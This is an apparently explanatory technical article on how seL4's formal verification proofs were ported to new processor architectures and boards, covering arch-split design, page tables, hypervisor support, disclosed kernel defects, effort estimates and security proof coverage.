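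The team therefore replaced such numbers with named constants throughout the specifications and, as far as possible, in the proofs. One such value, according to seL4's record of the change, was the size of an endpoint. Brecknell listed word size among the "more challenging" things that the proofs should one day treat as settings.

The split depends on a single setting, `L4V_ARCH`, so the team handles optional features as separate architectures. For example, 32-bit Arm with hypervisor mode has its own folder beside the one for ordinary 32-bit Arm. This is manageable for a single feature, but with three independent optional features, one processor family would need up to eight folders.

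## How was the proof extended from 32-bit Arm to x86-64, RISC-V and AArch64?

Between 2016 and 2024, the seL4 team ported the functional correctness proof from the first 32-bit Arm processor to a newer one, to a variant with hypervisor mode, and then to x86-64, RISC-V and AArch64. The arch-split let the team share many of the general invariant proofs, but for each port the team still had to specify everything that interacts with the hardware and prove both refinement steps for a new version of the C code.

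### What a port must supply

Porting the kernel takes new C and assembly code. Porting the proof takes six more things:

1. A model of the machine in Isabelle. It fixes the word size and the registers, and describes the effect of each hardware operation that the kernel uses, such as switching to another page table. The proof relies on this model but does not check it against the processor.
2. The architecture-specific part of the abstract specification, mainly page tables, the capabilities for them, and the calls that map and unmap memory.
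3. The same material in Haskell, for the design specification.
4. Invariants for the new structures, with a proof that every kernel operation preserves them. The engineers must also prove whatever the shared proofs assume about an architecture.
5. The design-level refinement proof. According to seL4's documentation, this proof also contains the invariants of the design specification, so the engineers must prove those for the new architecture too.
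6. The C refinement proof, for the C file that the preprocessor produces under the new configuration.

The work on these parts overlaps. For AArch64, the team set up the automatic tests at the start with a long list of proofs to skip, which they planned to shorten as verification proceeded.

Each finished port then needs its own maintenance. One kernel change in November 2020 required proof repairs for 32-bit Arm, x86-64 and RISC-V, according to the directory listing for Klein's *arm_hyp* (2020), an update to the C proofs.

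### From ARMv6 to ARMv7

The original proof covered a kernel for the KZM, an evaluation board with an ARMv6 processor. Brecknell writes in *Remove support for ARMv6, i.MX31 and KZM* that nobody has verified that version since early 2016. The 32-bit Arm proof now uses the Sabre Lite board, which has an ARMv7 processor.

The move from ARMv6 to ARMv7 was probably the smallest of the ports. A running thread needs quick access to two addresses, one for its private data and one for its message buffer. Other processors keep both in registers, but the KZM's processor had too few, so the kernel mapped an extra page of memory, the "globals frame", into every thread. Brecknell describes this workaround as the main difference between ARMv6 and ARMv7 support in seL4. He names no funder for the move and gives no figure for its effort.

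The KZM version stayed in the source tree without a proof, and by June 2018 it was failing. This was because the team had changed `setCurrentPD`, a function that tells the processor which page table to use, in the Haskell prototype but not in the C code for ordinary 32-bit Arm. They had made the change while extending the hypervisor variant to run several virtual machines.

The C proof for ordinary 32-bit Arm should have failed as well. It passed because the Isabelle model of the machine contained a second, handwritten definition of the function, and the proof compared the C code with that one. Kolanski wrote in the *Commit Graph* that the C code seemed "correct when it wasn't". He deleted the handwritten definition, loaded the one generated from Haskell and updated the proofs for the corrected C code. The refinement argument was valid, but it relied on the wrong description of the hardware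 operation.

Another mistake at this level involved two ARMv7 processors, the Cortex-A8 and Cortex-A9. The kernel used the same instructions on both to lock entries in the cache of address translations, but the A9 has a slightly different interface and its documentation doesn't mention these instructions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported the problem. According to the release notes for seL4 13.0.0, the developers concluded that the instructions had no effect and therefore removed them for the A9.

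### Hypervisor mode on 32-bit Arm

A hypervisor runs operating systems, such as Linux, as guests in virtual machines. Arm processors have a hypervisor mode that is more privileged than the mode an operating system kernel normally uses. If seL4 runs in hypervisor mode, a guest kernel can run in the normal kernel mode and remain under seL4's control.

A guest's memory accesses go through two translations. The guest's page tables translate a program's address into what the guest treats as a physical address, and seL4's page tables translate that into the actual physical address. The kernel also needs a new object, the virtual processor (VCPU), which holds a guest's registers while something else is running. When the kernel switches threads, it may have to save one VCPU and load another.

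The new object brings new invariants, including that the VCPU in use always belongs to the current thread. Otherwise, one guest could run with another's registers. Trying to prove this invariant exposed a problem, which the team fixed first in the 32-bit version. Klein and Lewis, engineers at Proofcraft, write in their notes on later changes to l4v that the same fix then went into AArch64.

Adrian announced in *ARM Hypervisor extensions in master* (2016) that the hypervisor code had reached the main branch for the TK1 and Odroid XU boards and was now a target for verification. That July, Gernot Heiser wrote in *Full virtualisation supported on ARM* (2016) that he expected the proof in the first quarter of 2017. The team was still working on the design-level part in June 2017, so it apparently finished the proof later that year.

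Kolanski and colleagues list four funders for the 32-bit Arm proofs, with and without hypervisor mode: DARPA, the US Army, AOARD (a US Air Force research office for Asia) and NICTA, the Australian institute where the team then worked. They don't state the funding amounts or how much effort the proofs took.

The proof leaves out the System MMU, which restricts the memory a device can access. The kernel supported it on the TK1 by 2016, but the seL4 project still lists address translation for devices as a feature that no verified configuration covers. The verified hypervisor configurations for 32-bit Arm also exclude floating-point arithmetic.

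Even for the covered features, refinement can't show that the specification lists everything a guest needs. Version 14.0.0 fixed a bug in the 32-bit hypervisor variant, which did not save and restore one timer-control register with a VCPU's other timer registers (seL4, 2025). The specification presumably left out the same register, in which case the C code matched it.

### x86-64 and the change to 64-bit words

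The x86-64 proof was the first seL4 proof for a 64-bit processor. Gerwin Klein announced it on seL4's mailing list in July 2018. DARPA funded it, according to Kolanski and colleagues.

The change of word size affected many parts of the kernel unrelated to memory. Isabelle treats 32-bit and 64-bit words as different types, so a lemma stated for one does not apply to the other. In April 2017 the team reworked its lemmas about words to make them, in the words of the log, "arch agnostic-ish". Object sizes also changed, and the proofs about untyped memory depend on them. On x86-64, a thread control block takes 2,048 bytes (2¹¹) and an endpoint takes 16 bytes (2⁴).

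Addresses have 64 bits, but the processor does not translate all of them. The format that seL4 uses has four levels of page tables with 9 bits for each level, and another 12 bits select a byte within a page:

*4 × 9 + 12 = 48*

The remaining 16 bits must all be copies of the highest translated bit. An address that obeys this rule is "canonical". For example, 2⁴⁷ − 1 is canonical because its highest translated bit is 0 and so are the 16 bits above it. 2⁴⁷ is not canonical because its highest translated bit is 1 but the bits above it are 0.

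At first this rule also affected the shared proofs. In mid-March 2017 the general model of how user programs run included a check for canonical addresses, so 32-bit Arm needed a definition of "canonical" too, one that counted every address as canonical. Two weeks later Brecknell moved the check into the x86-64 function that looks up a page, and Arm no longer needed the definition.

Other x86 features required new places in the general kernel where an architecture could add its own behaviour. One is a function that runs after a thread's registers change and has an effect only on x86-64.

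Another concerns deleting capabilities. An invariant requires that whenever a capability to handle an interrupt exists, the kernel has set a bit for that interrupt. The kernel must delete the capability before clearing the bit, because the opposite order would briefly break the invariant. In February 2018 Joel Beeren, one of the engineers, turned this special case into a general step after every deletion, to which each architecture can add actions. The likely reason was I/O ports, a separate set of addresses through which x86 programs communicate with devices. Two months later Beeren was repairing Arm proofs after the x86-64 version had gained a new kind of I/O port capability.

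The log also records a fault in the handling of interrupt numbers, which Brecknell fixed in October 2017 while the port was under way. It is unclear whether the port uncovered the fault. A system call discarded the upper bits of an interrupt number before checking whether the number was valid. If it had kept only the lower eight bits, for instance, it would have treated a request for interrupt 261 (256 + 5) as one for interrupt 5. The call now rejects such numbers. The old proofs held for the old code, so the specification must have allowed the truncation.

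According to Klein's announcement, the x86-64 proof does not cover the kernel's fast path or its support for VT-x and VT-d. VT-x is Intel's hardware support for virtual machines, the counterpart of Arm's hypervisor mode. VT-d translates devices' memory accesses, as the System MMU does on Arm. None of the three has been verified since. The verified x86-64 configuration includes floating-point support.

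Because the proof omitted VT-x, it did not catch a critical defect in VT-x builds from version 4.0.0 to version 13.0.0, which the release notes for version 14.0.0 disclosed in November 2025. The kernel kept incorrect records of its VCPU objects. A program could crash the system by creating several VCPUs from the same untyped region, or by deleting and creating them in a certain order. It needed only a capability to untyped memory and one to a table of capabilities. Most programs in a static system have neither, but in a dynamic system the components that allocate objects commonly have both.

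Mathieu Mirmont of the company Neutrality found and fixed the defect. The invariants about memory reuse cover creating and deleting kernel objects, so a proof of the VT-x code could hardly have succeeded with these records. The release notes list a second VT-x fix, for a case in which the kernel kept using a VCPU's floating-point state after deleting the VCPU.

### RISC-V

The RISC-V proof followed in June 2020. In *RISC-V (RV64) is the third ISA with verified seL4*, Heiser (2020) says it reached the same level as the x86-64 proof, from the abstract specification to the C code. HENSOLDT Cyber, a German company, funded the work because it was building a secure processor based on an open RISC-V design and wanted a secure operating system for it. Heiser discloses an interest in the company in *seL4 is verified on RISC-V!* (2020), a post on his blog, microkerneldude. Kolanski and colleagues also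 credit Trustworthy Systems at UNSW with support.

Four months earlier, Heiser (2020) had reported in *seL4 Microkernel Status Update* that porting the kernel was straightforward and that the proof benefited from what he called the architecture's "cleanness". Its page tables are uniform, so they need only one recursive walk and do not need the invariant about matching entries that 32-bit Arm requires.

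The kernel also avoids some hardware configuration on RISC-V, because firmware sets up the hardware and emulates features that the processor lacks. The firmware runs in a separate "machine mode", which is more privileged than the "supervisor mode" seL4 runs in. Part of the simplification therefore comes from leaving work to firmware that the proof doesn't cover. Heiser counts the explicit separation as an advantage but adds that someone should verify the firmware too.

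The uniform page tables also caused some difficulty, which Heiser attributes to "less typing". On 32-bit Arm, entries in upper and lower tables have different types in the specification, so Isabelle's type checker rejects a definition that confuses them. On RISC-V they have the same type. An entry that maps a 4 KB page in a lowest-level table would map 2 MB if it were one level higher and its address were suitably aligned. Because the types don't rule out this mistake, the engineers have to prove that each table stays at its proper level.

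The published accounts of the RISC-V proof mention no defects found in the C code and give no effort figures. The verified configuration excludes floating-point arithmetic and hypervisor mode. RISC-V's hypervisor extension was still a draft in early 2020, and the kernel supported it only in a separate branch. The 2020 result also excluded the fast path, and the seL4 project still lists the fast path proof as in progress.

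The proofs still did not cover 64-bit Arm when Heiser wrote in the June post that they now covered "all the important ISAs" (instruction sets). In March he had told the seL4 mailing list that demand for 64-bit Arm was strong.

### AArch64

Lack of funding delayed the AArch64 port. In March 2020, Gernot Heiser called on the company Arm to help fund it. In October 2022, Kolanski and colleagues had funding only for the invariants and still needed money for both refinement steps. Proofcraft completed the whole functional correctness proof on 1 April 2024, with funding from the NCSC.

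According to the *Commit Graph* for April 2022, Kolanski started the specification by copying the Haskell files for RISC-V, replacing just enough names to make them compile, and adding a large "FIXME" to warn colleagues. He and Klein then compared the files with the C code one by one. They adapted the VCPU code from the hypervisor variant of 32-bit Arm and copied its memory barriers, instructions that force memory accesses into a certain order. They took the check for valid interrupt numbers from the ordinary 32-bit version.

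Copying the RISC-V files also brought over some conditions that did not suit AArch64. For example, the RISC-V files required one kernel address to be lower than another. AArch64 does not need this condition in hypervisor mode, and it is false on some boards, so Klein later removed it.

#### Page tables and hypervisor mode

The verified AArch64 configuration runs in hypervisor mode, where the kernel has its own page table. The team could therefore drop the RISC-V step of copying the kernel's mappings into the top-level table of every address space. A thread without a valid address space now gets an empty table.

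However, the top-level table can differ in size from the others. Take a configuration with 40-bit addresses. The lowest 12 bits select a byte in the page, and two levels of ordinary tables use 9 bits each. That leaves

*40 − 12 − 2 × 9 = 10*

bits for the top level, so its table needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries instead of the usual 512. Klein changed two functions, which calculate the position of an entry and the number of address bits still to translate, and the rest of the lookup code then worked unaltered. He also added a flag to page-table capabilities to mark a top-level table. "Amazingly", he noted, only the code that creates these capabilities was affected.

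The C proof also needed a record of table types, because an address in C memory does not by itself show whether the table there has 512 or 1,024 entries. Klein, McInerney and Brecknell describe changes that add this record to the C model as ghost state, matching the record in the two specifications.

#### Virtual machine identifiers

A processor caches recent address translations and tags each one to avoid using one program's translations for another. The tag is a hardware address-space identifier (ASID) in the ordinary mode of 32-bit Arm and a virtual machine identifier (VMID) in hypervisor mode on AArch64.

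seL4 also has ASIDs of its own, which it uses to find address spaces and which are separate from the hardware's. The kernel must therefore record which VMID it has given to which seL4 ASID. If two address spaces had the same VMID at the same time, one guest could access memory through the other's cached translations.

Klein adapted the existing 32-bit Arm code for hardware ASIDs, but the kernel now stores the VMID beside the address of the top-level page table, in the "ASID pool" that holds the entry for that address space, instead of in one global map. Klein complained in the log that the names were unfortunate "in multiple dimensions", since the C code's `asid_map` is not a map and the hardware ASIDs in it are VMIDs.

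The new arrangement led to at least one error in the abstract specification. An operation read an ASID pool, called a function that changed the pool, and then wrote back a modified version of its outdated copy. Klein matched the C code by adding a second read just before the write.

#### Floating-point registers

Saving all the floating-point registers at every thread switch takes time, and many threads never use them, so the kernel switched them lazily. When it changed to another thread, it left the old values in the registers and disabled the floating-point unit. If the new thread tried to use the unit, the processor raised a fault, and the kernel then saved the old values and loaded the new thread's.

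Kolanski's model leaves most of this out. Each thread's context contains 64 floating-point registers, as though every thread had its own set. If thread A leaves a value in a register, and thread B then runs without using the floating-point unit before A resumes, the value stays in the hardware and the kernel has to keep track that it belongs to A. The model treats the value as part of A's context throughout. The only operation still visible in the model is for a thread that the kernel is about to delete.

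A proof with this model shows that the rest of the kernel handles threads with floating-point state correctly, but it assumes that lazy switching works. Version 14.0.0 replaced the fault-based method with a flag in each thread control block, which programs can set for threads that don't need the floating-point unit.

#### The fast path and changes to the C code

The AArch64 proof includes the fast path, unlike the x86-64 and RISC-V proofs. The published accounts don't explain why. The original fast-path proof for 32-bit Arm took five person-months, so the extra work was probably small compared with the whole port, and the engineers could use the earlier proof as a guide.

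The C code was changing while the team wrote the specification, and Klein called one function "a bit speculative since the C is not there yet". Some of the changes also affected the older 32-bit Arm port. When a guest caused a memory fault, the kernel used to translate the address of the faulting instruction through the guest's page tables before reporting it. In June 2022, according to a later part of the *Commit Graph*, the team updated the specifications and proofs for both Arm hypervisor variants after the C code dropped this translation. Programs on 32-bit Arm now receive the untranslated address, as they do on AArch64.

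#### Defects

Most of the faults that Klein and Lewis record from the AArch64 work were in the specification, which in one case checked the wrong one of two capabilities. They also found a C comment that gave the upper limit of the kernel's memory window as 2⁴⁸ − 2³⁰, which would have been unsafe. The code itself used the correct value, 2⁴⁰ − 2³⁰.

A fault in the kernel's behaviour came to light only after functional correctness was complete. It could undo changes that a virtual machine monitor, the user program that manages a guest, had made to the guest's timer:

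1. A thread with a VCPU is running.
2. The kernel switches to a thread without one. It disables the VCPU but leaves its state loaded in the hardware.
3. The monitor writes new values to the VCPU's timer registers.
4. The kernel switches back to the first thread and restores the old values.

Ryan Barry found this fault during the integrity proof for AArch64, and Alison Felizzi found it independently. The functional correctness proof had passed, so the abstract specification presumably described the same behaviour. The integrity proof checks who may change what, so it exposed an unwanted write that the specification allowed.

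The same release fixed a bug that could give a guest access to the floating-point unit. The kernel saved the register that controls this access, changed it in the hardware to allow access, and then sometimes saved it again, overwriting the guest's correct setting. The simplified floating-point model may have hidden the bug, since it leaves out most operations on the unit.

Build options can also produce a hypervisor build that the proof doesn't cover. According to the release notes, seL4 16.0.0 (2026) changed the defaults of two Arm hypervisor options, which had differed from the settings in verification builds. One option controls whether the kernel saves certain debugging registers of a VCPU, on 32-bit Arm only, and the other controls how the kernel adjusts a guest's clock.

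### What the ports cost

No announcement or talk about these ports gives a figure in person-months or person-years for a completed one. The closest figure is in a reply by Heiser under *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code*. When a reader asked how many person-months the proof would take on a 64-bit Arm model, Heiser answered that the functional correctness proof was in progress and needed "still a few person-years" of highly specialised work. The reply is undated, but Heiser's next one in the exchange links to a talk at the 2022 seL4 Summit, so the figure probably covers the work that remained after the first months of the port.

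| Port | Earliest evidence of proof work | Functional correctness complete | Published effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm with hypervisor mode | mid-2016 | 2017 | none |
| x86-64 | March 2017 or before | July 2018 | none |
| RISC-V | July 2018 or before | June 2020 | none |
| AArch64 | April 2022 | April 2024 | "a few person-years" still to do |

The x86-64 port took at least 16 months, and the RISC-V and AArch64 ports took about two years each. Effort can't be calculated from these durations because the number of engineers is unknown and funding for AArch64 arrived in stages. The durations also don't show the time savings that Klein and Kolanski reported for RISC-V.

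Earlier work suggests that Heiser's estimate of "a few person-years" for the AArch64 port is plausible. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces to the original design-level proof took 1.5 to 2 person-years, and a port replaces much of this material and also needs a C proof. If "a few" means three, the port took a little over a quarter of the 11 person-years spent on the two original refinement proofs. Trustworthy Systems once estimated that repeating the entire seL4 project, including design and implementation, would take less than 10 person-years.

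In his March 2020 message, Heiser predicted that AArch64 would be easier to verify than 32-bit Arm had been, because the team had already learned a great deal, the x86-64 and RISC-V ports were resolving the difficulties of 64-bit words, and the proofs had become somewhat more abstract. His later estimate fits this prediction. He also expected AArch64 to be "essentially a new port, similar to RISC-V", because its privileged features differ so much from those of 32-bit Arm.

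AArch64 needed its own invariants and its own proofs of both refinement steps, but much of its design was reused. The page-table design came largely from RISC-V and the virtual-processor design from 32-bit Arm, including a fix prompted by an earlier proof. Most of the new difficulties came from combining the two, as with the larger top-level page table and the VMIDs. A port therefore takes less work if an earlier one has already dealt with similar hardware, even on a different processor family.

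### Architectures without a proof

seL4 also runs on processors for which no proof exists. A 2025 list of platforms from seL4 marks the 64-bit PC as verified but not the 32-bit PC. There is no verified configuration for 32-bit RISC-V either, and its code had a fault that the proofs would be expected to catch. Until version 14.0.0 the kernel used the wrong size for a thread control block when floating-point support was on. In a verified configuration the C proof has to match the size of every kernel object with the specification.

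These gaps can last indefinitely if nobody pays to close them. A 32-bit x86 proof could reuse some of the x86-64 work on I/O ports and some of the Arm work on 32-bit words, but its page tables would need their own specification and invariants. No roadmap or talk mentions a plan for such a proof.

Heiser expected IBM's Power architecture to be "significantly more work" than AArch64. Much of the effort in any port goes into virtual memory, and he noted that the page tables of all the other architectures are at least superficially similar. Power processors have traditionally used a hashed page table instead, where the processor calculates from the address where to look in one large table. There is no tree of tables to follow, so the recursive page-table walk and the inductive proofs about it would not apply.

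POWER9, the processor that prompted the question, can also use a tree of tables, and a port that supports only that format might cost less than Heiser feared. His estimate remains untested. He saw no demand for a Power port in 2020, and the 2025 platform list contains only Arm, RISC-V and Intel machines.

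## Why did each new board once need proof work, and does it still?

A new board usually has a processor whose instructions and page tables the proof already covers. Yet in early 2024, when the DARPA-funded INSPECTA project began, seL4 ran on 29 platforms and the proofs held for five of them. The other boards differed from the verified ones largely in a few numbers that the proofs depended on.

### How a board's numbers entered the proof

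To port seL4 to a board, a developer states where the board's memory begins and ends, where its devices are, and which features it has, such as a particular interrupt controller. Klein (2023) explained in the talk *Reducing the reliance on verification experts for seL4 proofs* that the specification contained these facts as fixed values, which the team had checked against one board.

The C code had the same problem because Isabelle reads it only after the preprocessor has run. In the source code, `maxIRQ` stands for the highest interrupt number on the board, and the kernel rejects any number above it. The preprocessor replaces this name with its value. In an example from *The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms* (Klein, 2025), the check `hw_irq > maxIRQ` reaches the prover as `hw_irq > 187`.

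If the next board's highest interrupt number is 159, the check in the C model contains 159, and the table of interrupt states has 160 entries instead of 188. A lemma that mentions 187 or 188 no longer applies, even if its proof didn't depend on the exact number. Isabelle's simplifier can make this worse by turning 187 + 1 into 188, because the resulting goal doesn't show where the 188 came from.

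### The cost of a board

In January 2020 Klein wrote on the seL4 mailing list that the proofs for most ARMv7 boards without hardware virtualisation would need either no adjustment or from an hour or two to a few days of work, provided only a few hardware constants changed. Boards with virtualisation tended to need more work, but the team had little experience with them. By 2023 his estimate for a new platform was "between a few days and a few weeks". A company that wanted a new board could hire Proofcraft to do the work.

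Updating the proof for a new board was usually easy, and most of the difficulty lay in maintaining it afterwards. Proofcraft kept each board's changes on a separate branch of the proof repository, so engineers had to apply every later change in the main proofs to all the branches. Klein said a single proof check took more than six hours. At that rate, checking the 32 platforms on seL4's list separately would take over 190 machine-hours for every change. When a proof broke, engineers had to repair many copies, which Klein called "boring and expensive".

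The team automated part of this upkeep. As seL4's *Automated Platform Branches* describes, each change to the main proofs triggers the following steps for every board with its own branch:

1. A server tries to reapply the board's changes on top of the new main version, an operation called a rebase.
2. If that succeeds, it stores the result as a candidate branch and runs all the proofs for that board.
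3. If the proofs pass, the candidate replaces the old branch.
4. If the rebase or the proof run fails, the old branch stays as it was, and an engineer repairs the candidate by hand.

Users therefore always have a proof for their board that worked with some version of the kernel, though perhaps not the newest. The repairs are usually very small, but each branch needs its own proof run, so the workload grows with the number of boards.

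### Replacing a number with conditions

Klein considered generating the numbers in the specification from the C configuration. With some changes to the proofs, the same scripts might then pass for all reasonable values. He rejected this as insufficient because someone would still have to run the full proofs for every combination of settings. He proposed instead to find conditions on the values that suffice for the proof, and to prove once that every value meeting them is safe.

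One of his examples is the physical base address, where the memory available to the kernel begins. In his sketch, it must be aligned to a certain number of bits, greater than one value and smaller than another configuration value. The simplified case below uses invented numbers to show what alignment contributes.

The kernel sees physical memory through a window of virtual addresses. If *B* is the physical base address and *W* is the start of the window, physical address *p* appears at virtual address

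*v = p − B + W*

To map memory in blocks of 16 MB (2²⁴ bytes), the kernel needs *v* to be a multiple of 2²⁴ whenever *p* is. For a board with *B* = 256 MB and *W* = 3,584 MB, an old-style proof substitutes these values, calculates that the offset *W* − *B* is 3,328 MB, and checks that this is 208 × 16 MB. On a board with the same *W* whose memory starts at 1,024 MB, the offset is 2,560 MB. The old lemma about 3,328 MB is false for this board, although blocks still line up because 2,560 MB is 160 × 16 MB.

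The general version keeps *B* and *W* as names and assumes only what it needs:

*If 2²⁴ divides p, B and W, then 2²⁴ divides p − B + W.*

This holds because sums and differences of multiples of 2²⁴ are also multiples of 2²⁴. For each new board, someone only has to check that the base address is a multiple of 16 MB. A base of 1,024 MB passes, while 1,025 MB correctly fails because the kernel could not map 16 MB blocks correctly on such a board.

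In Klein's plan, the build system checks the conditions and generates the input for the proof. A developer who wants to be "really sure" can also rerun the proof. If a check fails, there is probably a real problem that needs an expert.

The conditions cannot show that a value is correct for the board, because a wrong device address may still be aligned and within range. Klein therefore expected people to keep validating the values by hand, and he thought testing on the actual hardware was usually easier for this than proof.

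### Keeping names in the C code

A proof can treat a number as a named constant only if the preprocessor keeps the name. Klein compared three ways to do this for `maxIRQ`. A read-only global variable is simple, but the compiler may not optimise it as well as a plain number. An enumeration, C's construct for named integer constants, works only for values of type `int`. The third option is a small inline function that returns 187. This is unusual C, but compilers treat it mostly like a literal number, and the function keeps its name in Isabelle.

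Array sizes needed a further tool. The kernel declares its table of interrupt states with `maxIRQ+1` entries. In the Isabelle model, an array's length is part of its type, and a type can contain the numeral 188 but not an expression such as `maxIRQ + 1`. Klein's team therefore added a command called `value_type`, used like this:

```
value_type irq_sz = maxIRQ + 1
```

The command calculates the number on the right, makes `irq_sz` a name for the corresponding type, and proves that this type has size `maxIRQ + 1`. Proofs can then use that equation without mentioning 188. If the next board has 160 entries, the script stays the same and the command calculates a different number. As with the arch-split, this makes the proof script reusable but doesn't give a single theorem for all sizes.

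### Options that add and remove code

Boards also differ in features, and developers choose among more than 120 configuration options. Some are numeric, such as the number of scheduling domains. Others switch code on or off, usually through the preprocessor directive `#ifdef`, so Isabelle receives a different program for each setting.

The preprocessor works on pieces of text, which don't have to be complete C expressions. In one of Klein's examples, a macro contains a comparison between two processor cores and ends with C's "or" operator. In a multicore build, this fragment joins the condition that follows it, and in a single-core build it disappears. A proof tool that reads C cannot interpret such a fragment without the code around it.

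Where possible, Klein's team replaces `#ifdef` with an ordinary `if`. Take code that should run only in hypervisor mode:

1. A macro turns the option into 1 if it is set and 0 if it is not, so that C can test it.
2. The `if` statement tests this value, and both the hypervisor code and the alternative stay in the source that Isabelle reads.
3. The build without hypervisor mode must now declare the functions that the hypervisor code calls. They can be empty because that build never calls them.
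4. The proof considers both cases without looking up the value of the option, so one proof covers both settings.

The compiler removes the branch that can't run, and Klein reports that the binary is the same as with `#ifdef`. The method is harder to use when an option changes the layout of a data structure, since an `if` chooses between statements. Version 15.0.0 partly addressed this problem. Lyons and colleagues list an extension to the bitfield generator, which produces code for packed data structures. The extension reduces the need for `#ifdef` in the definitions of those structures.

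In 2023, Klein's colleague Rafal Kolanski warned him not to promise a single proof that works with and without floating-point support. In 2025, Klein still listed settings and options as future work. He said the number of possible kernels was closer to 1,099,511,627,776 than to 700. The larger number is 2⁴⁰, the number of combinations of 40 independent on/off options. At six hours per proof run, one machine would need about 750 million years to check them all, so faster servers can't replace general proofs. Klein still thinks covering them all is achievable.

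### What the coverage figures count

Coverage rose quickly once the work began, but the published figures have different denominators.

| Date | Verified | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 of 32 (19%) | all platforms |
| Start of INSPECTA, 2024 | 5 of 29 (17%) | all platforms: 3 of 22 Arm, 1 of 5 RISC-V, 1 of 2 Intel |
| October 2024 | 18 of 32 (56%) | "configs", in McInerney's status talk |
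| 2025, summit abstract | 90% | Arm platforms only, up from 13% |
| September 2025, summit talk | 23 of 23 (100%) | Arm platforms only |
| September 2025, same talk | 25 of 30 (83%) | all platforms |

The 13% baseline in Klein's abstract for the seL4 Summit (2025) corresponds to 3 of 22 Arm platforms. It is somewhat low because it counts one board for each main variant of the proof and leaves out the Exynos 5 and the IMX8MM-EVK. Klein described both as verified in 2023, when their proofs were on separate branches. Including them would still leave most Arm boards without a proof.

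McInerney called his 32 items configurations, but he may have meant platforms, since Klein counted 32 platforms in 2023. McInerney's figure shows that much of the increase came before October 2024. One intermediate step appears in the kernel's change log, where Klein recorded in *configs* that the existing AArch64 configuration "now also works" for the ZCU102, the ZCU106 and the Raspberry Pi 4.

Proofcraft repeated the figure of 100% in a news item of 14 April 2026. The figure can only refer to Arm platforms, since most RISC-V boards and the 32-bit PC had no proof. According to the more exact release notes for version 14.0.0, every Arm platform that seL4 supports has "a verified configuration" (seL4, November 2025). Each of these boards therefore has at least one set of options for which functional correctness is proved, but its other settings may have no proof.

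The official list has grown since then. seL4's *Supported platforms*, which includes boards added in July 2026, gives a proof configuration for all 27 physical Arm boards but for only one of the nine RISC-V hardware entries, the HiFive Unleashed. Two other RISC-V boards, the HiFive Premier P550 and the Banana Pi BPI-F3, were added in versions 14.0.0 and 15.0.0 without a proof.

### A board without a proof engineer

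Klein's 2025 abstract also reports the first new platform for which the proofs held without involvement from proof engineers. He does not name the platform there, but it was probably the i.MX93, the only Arm platform his talk marks as new.

This is better evidence for the method than the percentages. Proof engineers had worked on the older boards while making the proofs general, so the success on those boards could partly reflect adjustments made for them. The i.MX93 tested whether the conditions also suited a board the proofs had not been written for. Several more Arm boards, including the Raspberry Pi 5, have since gained AArch64 proofs, but the release notes don't record whether any needed an expert's help.

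"Zero" refers to the extra proof work for that board. It excludes the work of generalising the proofs, for which Proofcraft has published no figure, and the work of keeping the board running. The seL4 Foundation requires a new platform to pass its test and benchmark suites, and it prefers contributors to supply hardware for continuous testing. A volunteer who takes charge of a platform is also expected to help "keep the verification passing".

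### What a verified board still leaves open

Developers can now choose among the Arm boards without losing the proof, as long as they use settings the proof allows. For example, the Raspberry Pi 3 has a 64-bit processor, but its listed proof is for the 32-bit Arm configuration. MCS is a more serious restriction because no Arm board has a complete functional correctness proof for an MCS kernel, even though the Foundation wants platform owners to keep the tests passing "especially for MCS".

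Every board's proof also relies on the same assumptions. In July 2026, version 16.0.0 fixed a critical defect in the 32-bit Arm kernel without hypervisor mode. According to the seL4 project, the defect was present in all previous versions, including verified configurations. A program with enough authority could keep an outdated capability to a page of memory after the kernel had unmapped the page. If the program then requested a cache operation on that page, the kernel tried to access the unmapped address and crashed. The proof assumed that cache operations work correctly, so repeating it with a different base address or interrupt number would not have exposed the fault.

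## Do the security, binary and timing results follow to a new architecture?

seL4's security, system initialisation, binary and timing results all rely on the functional correctness proof, but they also depend on details of the processor, so they must be established again for each new architecture. The security proofs show that the kernel stops programs from altering data (integrity) or learning it (confidentiality) without authorisation. The system initialisation proof covers the program that hands out capabilities when a system starts. Binary verification extends the C proof to the machine code, and worst-case execution time (WCET) analysis puts an upper limit on how long the kernel can take.

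The table shows the status as of December 2026. It covers the kernel without MCS, except where it mentions MCS and in the last row, where the RISC-V work analyses the MCS kernel.

| Result | 32-bit Arm | 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | AArch64 | 64-bit RISC-V | x86-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | 2009 | about 2017 | April 2024 | June 2020; MCS June 2026 | July 2018 |
| Integrity | 2011 | no | April 2025 | July 2021 | no |
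| Confidentiality | November 2012 | no | August 2026 | December 2021 | no |
| System initialisation | yes | no | started | no | no |
| Binary correctness | 2013 | no | no | May 2021 | no |
| Execution-time bound | lapsed about 2017 | no | no | in progress, with placeholder timings | no |

Some official pages are out of date. In May 2026, seL4's list of verified configurations still showed the AArch64 integrity proof as "in progress", a year after Proofcraft announced its completion on 29 April 2025. The same list omits the binary correctness proof for RISC-V, which dates from 2021. A slide from Sillitoe's July 2026 talk lists security proofs only for 32-bit Arm and RISC-V, although AArch64 already had an integrity proof.

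### Security proofs

The integrity and confidentiality proofs are about the abstract specification, so porting them doesn't involve the C code or the Haskell prototype and should take much less work than porting the refinement proofs. But they cover every kernel operation in the specification, including the architecture-specific ones.

The integrity proof starts from a policy that defines which components may affect which others. If the policy gives a network driver no authority over the flight control, the proof must show that no kernel call by the driver can change the flight control's memory or threads. A new architecture has its own page tables and memory-mapping calls, so the engineers must define what authority each new kind of capability gives and prove that every new call stays within the policy.

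Confidentiality requires a comparison between two runs. In simplified form, leaving out the flows of information that the policy allows, the engineers prove the following for a domain A:

*If states s and t look the same to A, and the kernel performs the same operation in both, the resulting states s′ and t′ also look the same to A.*

If *s* and *t* differ only in a secret that belongs to domain B, then A can never learn the secret through the kernel, except perhaps through timing.

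Both proofs were harder for AArch64 because its verified configuration includes virtual processors (VCPUs) and floating-point registers, which no earlier security proof had covered. The older hypervisor configurations have VCPUs and the x86-64 configuration supports floating point, but none of them has security proofs.

The proof can determine the owner of an object in memory from its fixed address. But the processor's registers also hold a VCPU's contents at times, and the kernel can leave them there when it switches to a thread without a VCPU. The values from B's VCPU may therefore still be in the registers while A is running. Two states that differ only in those values must look the same to A, so the proof can't count the registers as A's just because A is running. It can't ignore them either, because a kernel that failed to disable the VCPU would let A read them.

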